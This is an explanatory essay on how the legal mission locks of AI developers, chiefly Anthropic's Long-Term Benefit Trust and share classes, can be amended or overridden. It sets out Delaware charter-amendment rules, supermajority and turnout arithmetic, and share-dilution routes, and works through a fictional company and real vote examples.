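# How AI company mission locks can be undone, and what it costs to close the routes

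## What a mission lock is made of and who can change each part

A mission lock is a legal arrangement meant to stop a company's owners or managers from abandoning its stated mission. Several AI developers have adopted one, reasoning that their products could harm people who never bought them and have no say when the company weighs safety against revenue. The lock may be a clause in the company's founding document, a special share held by a trust, or a nonprofit that controls the business, and some companies combine these. All of them rest on documents that someone has the power to amend, so judging a mission lock mostly means finding out who holds that power.

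### How an ordinary company works

A corporation raises money by selling shares of its stock. Each share normally gives its holder a vote and a claim on the company's profits. Stockholders elect the directors but do not run the business. The directors together form the board, which appoints and oversees the chief executive.

A company files its charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, with the state in which it incorporates. The charter sets the company's purpose, classes of shares and voting rules. The bylaws rank below it and cover working matters such as how to call a meeting or form a committee. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, a charter amendment ordinarily needs a board resolution and then the approval of stockholders with a majority of the votes. Bylaws are easier to change, since the board can amend them on its own if the charter gives it that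 power, as charters commonly do. Stockholders can also amend them. A board can therefore remove a mission at a single meeting if it appears only in board policy or in bylaws the board has the power to amend.

Votes and money need not go together. A charter can create several share classes with different rights, so that a holder's voting power (its share of the votes on a given matter) differs widely from its share of the company's value. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is an extreme case. Its stock comes in five classes, three of which carry no claim on profits at all, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Amazon is in the opposite position. It owned about 14.6 percent of Anthropic after the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the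 IPO*, but it holds Class N stock, which has no vote on general matters. (OpenAI also has a Class N, with quite different rights.)

Directors have fiduciary duties to act with care and loyalty, in the interests of the corporation and its stockholders rather than their own. When Anthropic described its trust in 2023, it pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and concluded that all the key mechanisms of accountability in corporate law push directors towards stockholders' financial interests. A company that wants a different result has to change what directors must weigh, who elects them, or who controls the company.

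### A purpose clause in the charter

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit stated in a clause of its charter. Anthropic's clause commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that an American company files before it first sells shares to the public.

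The clause gives directors discretion more than it constrains them. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that PBC status lets directors legally weigh the public's interests but does not make them answerable to the public or give them any incentive to weigh those interests well. A plainer weakness is that the board and the stockholders, the people the clause is supposed to restrain, can rewrite it together because it is part of the charter.

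The purpose clause is better disclosed, since anyone can order a company's charter from the state. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes obtaining the current and past versions of the charter from Delaware while Anthropic was still a private company. The post advises others against reading them and says its writer would probably have missed a well-hidden loophole, so a charter can be public and still have almost no readers able to check it.

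### A special share held by a trust

A company can also have a trust, rather than its ordinary stockholders, elect some of its directors. The company's charter creates a special share whose main power is to elect directors, and the company issues that share to the trust. Most trusts exist for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust has no named beneficiaries, and its trustees serve a stated purpose.

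Anthropic's version is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, or LTBT, which holds the company's single share of Class T stock. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the trust's design as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees must use their powers to see that the company combines profit with its mission. Anthropic picked the original trustees, and trustees now pick their own successors. They decide by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, Zinner reports from the final prospectus. One of the five places was empty when Anthropic filed the prospectus. The committee includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Management therefore hears about a new trustee in advance, though the notice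 does not give the committee a veto.

This layer depends on two documents. The charter creates the Class T share and defines its powers. The trust agreement sets out the trustees' duties, how they choose successors, and how others can change the trust itself. In the original design, as Morley and colleagues describe it, a single set of procedures covered important changes to either document. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a board majority. Or a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees. Morley and colleagues call this supermajority override a failsafe, which is fair for a new and untested body, but it also lets stockholders change or end the mission lock over the trustees' objections.

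For years the public could read Anthropic's charter but not the trust agreement. On 7 October 2026 a LessWrong writer under the name loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter then in force had no provision for other stockholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. The writer inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which outsiders could not check. Someone reading only the charter would have thought the lock tighter than it was. Anthropic filed the trust agreement on 26 October, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) catalogues it among the 33 exhibits. After reading the main filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust.

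A trust can also fall short by not using its powers. In early October 2026, one of the four board seats that the LTBT fills was vacant, loops noted. Without any amendment, the vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

### Control by a nonprofit

A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors commonly elect their own successors, and the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, supervises its use of charitable assets. A nonprofit with the right to appoint a company's directors ultimately controls the company, but has no owners who would profit from it.

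The relevant documents are more scattered here. The nonprofit has its own charter and bylaws, which its board can ordinarily amend. The company's charter contains the appointment right, and changing that takes both the company's board and its stockholders. There may also be commitments to regulators. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that under OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation keeps the authority to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The memorandum also gives a safety committee inside the foundation explicit authority to stop the release of a model. OpenAI cannot change the memorandum alone because the attorney general also signed it.

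The attorney general has published the memorandum, but much else is not public. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it does not have to publish very much. She also worries that many of the foundation's directors sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. With this overlap, the foundation's consent may not be much of a check on the company.

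### Which companies have which layers

As of December 2026, Anthropic has a purpose clause and a trust with a special share. The trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders hold a separate Class F share with 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote, enough to decide the other three seats.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and now combines a purpose clause with nonprofit control. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation in an October 2025 restructuring, and the OpenAI Foundation controls that arm and owns 26 percent of it.

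xAI, the developer of the Grok models, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had a purpose clause and neither of the other layers. It registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's counterpart to the PBC, and gave up the status in 2024. It is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX and has none of the three.

Anthropic's Class F share is a form of founder control, not part of the lock, so it protects the mission only as long as the founders want it to. Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the publicly traded Class A shares. The share also has a sunset, a clause that ends a special voting right at a set date or event. It disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's Class T share has no sunset, but Anthropic has planned for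 the trust losing it. According to KSL, if the share passed to someone with no duty to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. The purpose clause would then be the only part of the lock still protecting the mission.

### The routes out

The table lists the main ways to undo a mission lock. The consents shown are the usual legal defaults, mostly under Delaware law, and a charter can require more. A class vote is a separate vote by the holders of one class of shares, who can block a change even if all other holders approve.

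| Route | Who starts it | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholder override of a trust | A large enough bloc of stockholders; at Anthropic, founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | The supermajority fixed in the governing documents, but not the trustees |
| Charter amendment | The board, by resolution | Holders of a majority of the votes, plus a class vote if the change would harm the rights of one class |
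| Loss or rewording of the benefit purpose | The board | The same as for other charter amendments, unless the charter sets a higher bar |
| Merger, or a move to another state | The board, together with the other company's board in a merger | Usually holders of a majority of the votes; whether a class vote applies can turn on the charter's wording |
| Conversion of nonprofit control into shares | The nonprofit's board and the company's leaders | The nonprofit's board, investors whose rights change and, in practice, the state attorney general |
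| Exits that need no amendment, such as asset sales, licences and staff departures | Executives, an outside buyer, or the staff themselves | Often the board alone; stockholders vote on a sale of substantially all the assets; nobody's consent for a resignation |

The board starts most of these changes, so the right to elect directors protects the mission more than a well-worded purpose does. A trust that has chosen a majority of the board has a good chance of stopping an unwelcome amendment before any stockholder sees it. But directors are not the trust's employees, and they may vote for a change that the trustees dislike. The trustees can replace them, but only if they learn of the plan in time.

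Assessing any of these routes requires knowing who can undo the lock, whose consent they need, how fast they can act, and who would find out. The answers should identify people rather than institutions wherever possible. The Class F holder, for example, is a group of seven colleagues. It also matters whether the people who must consent are independent of those asking.

A private company with a few large holders can amend its charter in a day, because Delaware lets stockholders act by written consent without a meeting unless the charter forbids it. A listed company generally has to send its stockholders an explanatory document well before they vote. Guardians may have less time than those stockholders. In the version of the charter that *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* examined, the company had to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before a transfer of stock with half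 or more of the voting power, which is a short time for part-time trustees to meet, take advice and replace a director.

A private company files a charter amendment with the state but need not announce it, so outsiders learn of it if someone happens to order a copy. A listed company must report a charter amendment to the federal securities regulator within days. Even then, the regulator's rules let it black out terms in commercial contracts that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial, and Rijo found large parts of Anthropic's supply and financing agreements redacted in this way. Anthropic has also promised a yearly account of its progress towards its mission, beginning with Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which closes with a commentary from the trust. A yearly report is a reasonable way to follow how the mission is faring, but it is unlikely to warn outsiders that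 someone is about to remove it.

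## Counting the votes needed to amend a charter

Most mission locks depend at some point on the charter, so their strength depends largely on how many votes it takes to amend it. The charter or the statute usually sets this threshold as a fraction, such as a majority or two-thirds, but the difficulty of reaching it also depends on which votes are counted. A proposal that almost nobody opposes can easily win two-thirds of the votes cast at a meeting and still fall short of two-thirds of all the votes that could be cast, if too few holders vote.

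### From board resolution to filing

Under Section 242 of the state's corporation law (Delaware Code, *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*), the board must first adopt a resolution that contains the proposed amendment and declares it advisable. It then either calls a special meeting of stockholders or puts the amendment on the agenda of the next annual meeting. Stockholders cannot start this process or amend the charter against the board's will, as the law-school text Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242* points out. If the board refuses a change they want, they must first replace the directors, which ordinary stockholders cannot do where a trust elects most of the board.

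The company must then notify stockholders of the vote between 10 and 60 days before the meeting, under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*. Only people who own shares on a record date set by the board can vote. The amendment passes if holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote approve it. Outstanding shares are those that investors, staff and others currently hold, so the total includes shares whose owners don't vote. Ordinary business is easier to pass, since by default it needs only a majority of the shares present at the meeting. If a charter gives some shares ten votes and others none, every proportion in the statute refers to votes rather than shares.

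If a company uses written consent instead of a meeting, section 228 requires signatures from holders with enough votes to pass the amendment at a meeting where everyone voted. The signers need not warn the other stockholders, who are entitled only to prompt notice afterwards. If the board has not fixed a record date, the record date is the day it adopts its resolution. A board and a friendly majority can therefore amend the charter before the minority hears of it.

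Finally, the company files a certificate of amendment with the state. Until the filing takes effect, the board can abandon the amendment without asking stockholders again, provided its original resolution reserved that right. So if a trust that elects directors replaces enough of them between the vote and the filing, the new board can still drop the change.

### When one class votes separately

Some amendments need a second majority, from the class of stock they affect. Section 242(b)(2) requires this separate vote if an amendment would change the number of shares the company may issue in that class, change their par value (a nominal price the charter assigns to each share), or adversely alter the powers, preferences or special rights of the class. If the amendment adversely affects only one series within the class, that series votes in place of the class. This is the only vote the charter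 cannot take away from a share, so even holders of non-voting stock have it.

The rule is very important for a trust that holds a special share. If the charter gives that share the power to elect directors, an amendment removing the power harms the share's class. The trust holds the only share in that class, so it can veto the amendment even if the charter doesn't explicitly give it a veto.

The veto covers little beyond the share's own rights. Deleting the company's mission probably would not trigger a class vote, because it takes nothing away from any particular class. Adding seats to the board might not trigger one either. A trust with the right to elect four directors would lose its majority if the board grew from seven seats to nine, even though the wording of its right would stay the same.

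Delaware's courts have also read the class-vote rule narrowly. Morris James' *Delaware Business Litigation Report* records that in January 2024 the state's Supreme Court held that stockholders' right to sue was not a "power" of a class. An amendment affecting that right therefore went through without separate class approval. Anyone drafting a lock would do better to list in the charter the changes that need the guardian's consent than to rely on the statutory class vote, which a merger can sometimes avoid.

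### Requiring more than a majority

Section 102(b)(4), in the Delaware Code's *Formation*, lets a charter require a larger vote than the default for any corporate action, whether from the stockholders as a whole, from one class or from the directors. For instance, a charter could require two-thirds of the stockholders' votes and the approval of five of the company's seven directors to change its mission.

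Section 242(b)(4) prevents an opponent from deleting the two-thirds requirement by simple majority and then deleting the mission the same way. Where a charter requires a greater vote than the statute does, only that greater vote can alter or repeal the requirement. This protection is automatic and also covers requirements for extra directors' votes.

The subsection covers requirements in the charter, so it does not protect a supermajority clause that appears only in the bylaws. It also protects only the clause itself. If the charter requires a two-thirds vote just for changes to the mission, a simple majority can still amend other provisions, including the one that sets how many voting shares the company may issue.

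Adding a supermajority clause is easier than removing one, since section 242 does not require two-thirds of the votes to adopt a two-thirds rule. A founder with 51 percent of the votes and a willing board can adopt a two-thirds requirement that holders of 60 percent cannot later remove. A founder can use this to fix a mission in place before selling shares, but can entrench other provisions the same way.

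### Who can pass a change and who can block it

Suppose a change needs a share *T* of all the votes, and holders with a share *s* already favour it. They are short by *T* − *s*. Only the remaining holders can make up the difference, and they have 1 − *s* of the votes between them. They must therefore supply this fraction of their own votes:

(*T* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

If *s* is at least *T*, the first group can pass the change alone. Any bloc with more than 1 − *T* of the votes can block a change, because the remaining votes fall short of *T*. Under a two-thirds rule, a bloc needs just over a third of the votes to block. A simple majority requires more than half the votes, so a bloc with exactly half can block.

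Quillon is a fictional AI developer in Delaware with a mission in its charter. It has four classes of stock, and every share has the same claim on profits.

| Holder | Shares (millions) | Votes per share | Share of value | Voting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 8 | 10 | 4% | 40% |
| Staff | 30 | 1 | 15% | 15% |
| Investors | 90 | 1 | 45% | 45% |
| A cloud-computing supplier | 72 | 0 | 36% | None |

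Under the default rule, an amendment needs more than 100 million of the 200 million votes. The founders and staff have 110 million, so once the board has proposed dropping the mission, they can approve the change without any investor's vote. Even without the staff, the founders need only a little over a sixth of everyone else's votes.

If the charter requires two-thirds instead, the target rises to about 133 million votes. The founders start with *s* = 0.40, so they need (0.667 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 44 percent, of the remaining votes. If the staff join them, *s* rises to 0.55, but they still need 26 percent of the investors' votes, about 23 million, so the two groups can no longer amend the charter without investor support.

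It has also given a veto over any change to the mission to the founders, and to the investors if they act together, but not to the staff. Whether the investors have a veto in practice depends on how many there are, since thirty funds with 1.5 percent each may never agree.

The supplier owns more than a third of Quillon but has no say over the mission. If the board proposed cutting the dividends on non-voting stock, the supplier could block the cut with a class vote. Amazon holds non-voting stock of this general kind in Anthropic. The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's general stockholder vote, except that the founders' share starts at 50.1 percent.

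### How new shares change the count

Everything so far assumes a fixed number of votes, but the board can usually add more by issuing shares. A charter states how many shares of each class the company may issue, and companies commonly leave some unissued so that they can raise money or pay staff. The board can sell those shares without amending the charter. Unless the charter gives existing holders a right to buy part of the new issue, they cannot insist on keeping their percentage.

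Suppose Quillon has 40 million investor shares left to issue and sells them all to a newcomer. The total rises from 200 million votes to 240 million, so the founders' 80 million votes are now exactly a third. The staff, the old investors and the newcomer together have the other 160 million, which is exactly the two-thirds needed to amend the charter, so the founders have lost their veto without selling a share or voting on anything. In general, if the company issues new votes equal to a fraction *n* of the existing ones, and a bloc buys none of them, its share of the vote falls from *s* to *s* / (1 + *n*).

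A company with no unissued shares left must amend its charter before it can issue more, and this step is often a weak point in a mission lock. Quillon's investors and staff hold 60 percent of the votes. They cannot change the mission, which needs two-thirds, but they can authorise 40 million more investor shares by simple majority. If the board then sells those shares to a buyer who agrees with them, together they will have the two-thirds needed to change the mission. To prevent this, a drafter has to apply the two-thirds requirement to increases in the number of voting shares as well as to changes in the mission.

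The threshold is even lower at a listed company. Since 2023, section 242(d) has let a company raise the authorised number of shares in a listed class if more votes are cast for the increase than against it, so unvoted shares do not count. In *Salama v. Simon* (2024), a stockholder argued that a company had opted out of this rule because its charter referred to a majority of the voting power of all outstanding stock. Delaware's Court of Chancery found the statute ambiguous but ruled for the defendants. The charter clause dated from 2018, and the court thought legislators had meant the new rule to override such wording, according to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's guide *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

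That left some doubt about clauses written after 2023. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 353* (2026), in force since 1 August 2026, removed that doubt. A clause that only restates the majority-of-outstanding standard no longer prevents the easier rule from applying, regardless of when the company adopted the clause. To prevent that, the charter must state that section 242(d) does not apply or require a greater vote, such as two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock. Copying an older charter's wording into a new lock will therefore give less protection than the wording seems to offer.

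Issuing a new class of stock can shift voting power faster than issuing more shares of an existing class. Creating a class normally takes a charter amendment, but the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* lets a charter authorise a block of stock in advance and leave the board to decide its terms, including its votes. If Quillon had a million shares of this "blank-check stock", its board could give each share 100 votes and sell them all to an ally. The buyer would own about half a percent of the company but hold a third of the votes, and the founders' share of the votes would drop to 27 percent. Stock exchanges restrict such issues at listed companies, so the danger is greatest while a company is private. A board that supports the mission could use the same power against stockholders who want to end it.

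### Why turnout matters

At a company with thousands of stockholders, many never vote. When the rule counts outstanding votes, not voting has the same effect as voting against. If the rule requires a fraction *T* of outstanding votes and only a fraction *t* is cast, supporters need *T* / *t* of the votes cast. With a two-thirds rule and 70 percent turnout, they need about 95 percent.

| Turnout | Support needed among votes cast: majority of outstanding | Two-thirds of outstanding | Three-quarters of outstanding |
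|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 74% | 83% |
| 80% | 63% | 83% | 94% |
| 70% | 71% | 95% | Impossible |
| 60% | 83% | Impossible | Impossible |

Low turnout matters less when a large holder always votes, because only the other holders' turnout can fall. Quillon's founders needed 44 percent of the other holders' votes when everyone voted. If only 60 percent of those votes are cast, the founders need 74 percent of those cast.

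In June 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA failed to pass a board proposal to remove every supermajority requirement from its charter. The change itself needed the votes of two-thirds of all outstanding shares. NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2025) reported 16.02 billion shares in favor and only 153 million against. The company's proxy statement (NVIDIA, 2025), the document sent to stockholders before the vote, set out the voting rules and listed 24.39 billion shares outstanding. The proposal therefore received 65.7 percent of the outstanding shares and fell about 240 million shares short of the required 66.7 percent.

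The amendment failed almost entirely because too few shares were voted, rather than because shareholders opposed it. Many people hold shares through a broker, who cannot vote on a charter amendment like this one without the owner's instructions. Brokers represented 3.2 billion uninstructed shares at the meeting, 13 percent of the company. These counted towards the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, but had the same effect as votes against the amendment. Another fifth of the shares were not represented at all. Only 66.4 percent of the outstanding shares were voted or marked as abstaining on the proposal, so it would have failed even if all of them had been voted in favour.

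NVIDIA's board did not try again the next year. When a stockholder, John Chevedden, asked for another attempt, NVIDIA (2026) replied that returning to the subject would not be an effective use of time and resources. Stockholders backed Chevedden's request by 14.6 billion votes to 2.2 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Shareholders Approve Simple Majority Voting Standard and Re-Elect Board* (2026). The vote was advisory, and the 14.6 billion votes in favor were about 60 percent of the outstanding shares, too few for a binding amendment.

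The cinema chain AMC had a similar result in December 2025. BriefGlance's *AMC's Governance Paradox* (2025) reported that proposals to make the board more accountable won over 90 percent of the votes cast but still failed. At the same meeting, stockholders approved a large increase in the number of authorised shares. Delaware's easier rule for authorising more listed shares probably explains the difference. A listed company may therefore find it much easier to authorise shares that would dilute a mission lock's defenders than to fix a fault in the lock.

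Even a simple majority of outstanding shares can be hard to reach. Morrison (2026), in *Shareholder Approval Is Not Guaranteed for Texas and Nevada Reincorporations*, summarises five votes in 2026 at large, widely held companies whose managers wanted to move their legal home. Support averaged 53 percent of the shares outstanding, and two proposals fell short of a majority.

Low turnout makes a charter harder to amend, which helps protect a mission written in before a company goes public but makes it harder to add one later. It would be unwise to rely on low turnout for protection, though. A private company with a dozen stockholders can collect every signature it needs, and a few large funds that always vote can supply most of the votes a listed company needs. A determined board can also work harder for votes than NVIDIA's did in 2025, when the company expected to pay about $17,000 for outside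 help with its proxy vote. Chevedden suggested adjourning the meeting for up to two weeks to gather more votes, which might well have closed the gap of one percentage point.

### Common mistakes in reading a threshold

Four mistakes can make a lock look stronger or weaker than it is.

- Using the wrong denominator. NVIDIA's 16 billion favourable votes were 99 percent of those cast for or against, 83 percent of the shares represented at the meeting, and less than 66 percent of the shares outstanding. A clause that says only "two-thirds of the stockholders" needs a closer look at the definitions. In a company with high-vote shares, the reader also has to count votes and not shares.

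- Mishandling non-voting stock. It does not belong in the general count, and including it makes every other holder look weaker. If each of Quillon's voting shares carried a single vote, its investors would have 70 percent of the votes, although they own only 45 percent of all the shares. Leaving non-voting stock out of the analysis entirely is also wrong, because its holders can block an amendment that harms their own class.

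- Stopping at the first route. A charter or trust agreement may offer several ways to approve the same change, and the easiest one sets the real strength of the lock. The original design of Anthropic's trust, for example, had a supermajority override alongside the routes that needed the trustees' agreement.

- Assuming that the numbers will stay put. Section 102(d) lets most charter terms depend on outside facts, including an event or a decision by a named person, as long as the charter explains how. A threshold can therefore drop on a fixed date or when a founder leaves. Voting power can move even if the threshold does not. Many charters turn a founder's high-vote shares into ordinary ones on sale. If Quillon's did, and its founders sold half their shares, their voting power would fall from 40 percent to 24 and their veto over the mission would be gone.

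## Overriding a trust by stockholder vote: Anthropic

The lawyers who designed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 gave stockholders a way to change or end it against the trustees' wishes. Anthropic has since enlarged its board, rewritten its charter and sold shares to the public, so an override now depends on different people's votes. The best-known override thresholds, 75 and 85 percent, come from a charter that Anthropic has replaced.

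### The 2023 design

The trust began with the right to elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Once the trust had that majority, the trustees and directors could no longer change its terms on their own. Otherwise, the trustees could have picked directors and then, with those directors' consent, loosened the limits on their own power without asking any stockholder.

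That left the two stockholder routes, one with the trustees' agreement and one without. Morley and colleagues give two reasons why the supermajority needed to act without the trustees would grow over time: experience would show whether the trust worked, and the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. They give no percentages.

The same procedures covered the main contracts between the trust and the company. This matters because a strict rule in one document gives little protection if people can reach the same result under a looser rule in another.

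### The 75 and 85 percent thresholds

Anthropic's charter, which outsiders obtained from Delaware in 2024, gave the percentages. A charter amendment affecting the trust had to meet the "Transfer Approval Threshold", which stockholders could do in more than one way. One way was initially approval by holders of 75 percent of the voting power. That figure rose to 85 percent a year after a "Final Phase-In Date", according to Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that quotes the charter.

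The charter set the phase-in date as 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Longterm Wiki puts it in November 2024, so the 85 percent rule should have applied from November 2025. (The site's page on the 75 percent figure puts the rise itself in November 2024, which seems to miss the extra year.)

The charter also had an alternative to the 85 percent vote. It required approval from holders of 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock, plus a vote of preferred stock, the kind of share that investors in private companies usually hold. If seven founders held equal amounts, six of them would have had to agree. Six founders and the larger investors could therefore have met the test even if many employees and smaller holders objected. This route may have been the easier one, and describing the trust as protected by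 an 85 percent vote leaves it out.

Amending the trust's powers also required approval from at least 75 percent of the directors. On a board of five that meant four, so any two could block an amendment. The trust would therefore have had a good defence against charter amendments once it had elected two directors who shared its view, even without a majority. But this defence covered only the charter, and the trust agreement, which was still secret, could have contained another way to override the trust.

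### Where the override went

The charter in force by October 2026 contained no such override, so loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

Delaware law makes the trust agreement a sensible place for the stockholder override. If stockholders tried to strip the Class T share of its powers by amending the charter, the trust might be able to block them with its class vote, however many votes they had. If the trust agreement lets stockholders replace the trustees or end the trust, they can change who controls the share without changing its powers.

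An override of this kind could also bypass the board. Directors chosen by the trust may refuse to propose a charter amendment, but a trust agreement is a private legal document, and its parties can agree on an amendment process that excludes the directors. The change doesn't have to be filed with Delaware either. Whether Anthropic's agreement works this way depends on its amendment clause. A drafter who wants the board to be a second safeguard has to write that into the trust agreement as well as the charter.

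The charter mentioned another unpublished contract, a voting agreement to which the trust was apparently a party. According to loops, it might bind the trust to elect certain people. This could weaken the trust as effectively as an override, because the trust would keep its four seats but lose some of its freedom to choose who fills them.

Even large investors did not know the trust's terms until shortly before the share sale. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described a trust with undisclosed terms that could fill the board and block important decisions. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement, which Rijo lists as Exhibit 99.1, alongside an agreement among the founders.

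Readers can look up the current threshold in those exhibits and in the charter that took effect with the share sale. The old charter's 85 percent threshold helps in estimating what an override might take, but it may not have survived. The old alternative is very unlikely to have survived in its original form, since it relied on preferred stock and the new structure consists of five classes of common stock.

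### What each class votes on

In September 2026, ahead of its first sale of shares to the public (an initial public offering, or IPO), Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a special class of shares that would give its seven co-founders control of most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The draft filing described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The LLC, or limited liability company, exists to hold the founders' special share.

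The five classes have the following votes, according to Anthropic's registration statement.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote on general matters | Other votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, now four of seven |
| F (one share) | The founders' LLC | 50.1% | None listed on the filing's cover |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |
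| A | Public investors, the founders personally and others | 49.9% between them, one vote per share | None listed on the filing's cover |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None | Only where the law requires a vote |

The founders' 50.1 percent lets them win an ordinary stockholder vote but not pick the trust's directors, and the trust's majority of four board seats does not let it win a stockholder vote. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, adds that the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Newspaper reports that the trust can block decisions must therefore mean mostly that directors chosen by the trust can vote against them.

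The trust chooses four of the seven directors, but Zinner reports from the final prospectus that one of those four seats has an additional approval requirement. If someone else can reject the trust's choice for that seat, the trust can freely choose only three directors, which is not a majority. A prolonged disagreement could leave the seat empty and the board split three to three. Under the pre-IPO charter, the chief executive would have had the tie-breaking vote, so a disputed appointment would have favored management.

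The rules for Class N also affect the vote count over time. Amazon and Google together owned about 28 percent of Anthropic after the IPO. If either sells shares to an unrelated buyer, those shares generally become Class A and gain voting rights. A large sale by Amazon would dilute every existing Class A holder's vote but leave Class F at 50.1 percent.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

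Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders, who run the company, overrule the trust together with the employees. This is surprising at first sight because the original override protected stockholders from the trustees.

One way to test the reading is to suppose that Anthropic kept the old 85 percent rule, which counted voting power generally, without excluding the founders. Class F has 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. If an override is such a matter and the founders favour it, they need another 34.9 percentage points to reach 85 percent. Class A has the other 49.9 percent, so the founders need 34.9/49.9, or about 70 percent, of the Class A votes.

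The founders also own Class A shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg, or 1.68 billion in total. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Amazon, Google and the fund hold about a third of that total as Class N shares. That leaves at most about 11 billion Class A shares, of which the founders own around 15 percent. This estimate is rough because the number of shares was changing during the IPO, but it is good enough to show how the founders' personal holdings affect the result.

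| If the rule required | Class A support needed, with the founders using Class F in favour | Support needed from Class A holders other than the founders |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of all votes, counting Class F | 70% | 65% |
| 75% of all votes, counting Class F | 50% | 41% |
| 85% of Class A alone | 85% | 82% |
| 75% of Class A alone | 75% | 71% |

Under the first rule, the founders and employees could overrule the trust without other stockholders' votes only if the employees held about two-thirds of the remaining Class A shares. That seems unlikely at a company that has raised well over $100 billion from investors. So if Mowshowitz is right, the mechanism is probably not a plain 85 percent vote.

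Class E is the obvious candidate. Anthropic created it for employees, gave it no economic value and let it vote only on limited matters, which Popular AI calls "specified protections". A separate Class E vote would let employees approve or refuse a change to the trust whatever their shares were worth. It would also fill the gap left by the preferred stock, because the alternative that once needed the founders and the preferred holders would now need the founders and the employees. This is an inference from the structure, but it explains Mowshowitz's claim better than the arithmetic does.

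The protection such a vote would give depends on the employees. They have some reason to resist an attack on the mission, because many presumably chose Anthropic partly for its mission and would have to live with the result. But they also work for the founders, and many own shares that would gain value if the company dropped a costly safety policy. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. A researcher who left for OpenAI in protest at the company's direction could therefore no longer vote against it.

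The voting threshold for Class E matters as much as the existence of the class. If employees objected, a majority of all Class E shares would be much harder to win than a majority of the shares voted. How Anthropic distributes the shares matters too. Giving each employee one share would give a junior engineer the same say as a senior executive, while allocating shares by rank or length of service would shift power towards management.

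### The founders' veto

Counting Class F shares makes an override easier if the founders support it, but also lets them block any override they oppose. Under an 85 percent rule, any bloc with more than 15 percent of the votes can stop a change. The founders hold 50.1 percent, so an outside investor could not force an override even by buying every Class A share on the market.

Because Class F counts in the vote, an activist fund cannot reach the supermajority needed to remove the trustees without the founders. This answers an old worry that a fund could in theory buy enough stock to remove them, put in directors who cared only about profit, and sell once the share price had risen. The investors who bought stock in the IPO have very little power of their own. They acquired 1.127 billion Class A shares, according to Anthropic (2026), which is about a tenth of the class and 5 percent of the general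 vote.

If the rule counted Class A alone, the founders' position would be much weaker. They hold around 15 percent of the class, which would put them close to the blocking line. Giving shares away could easily take them below it, and each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. They would not necessarily lose the votes on donated shares, though. The IPO exhibits include two irrevocable proxies (permissions to vote someone else's stock) that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote the shares of two charities.

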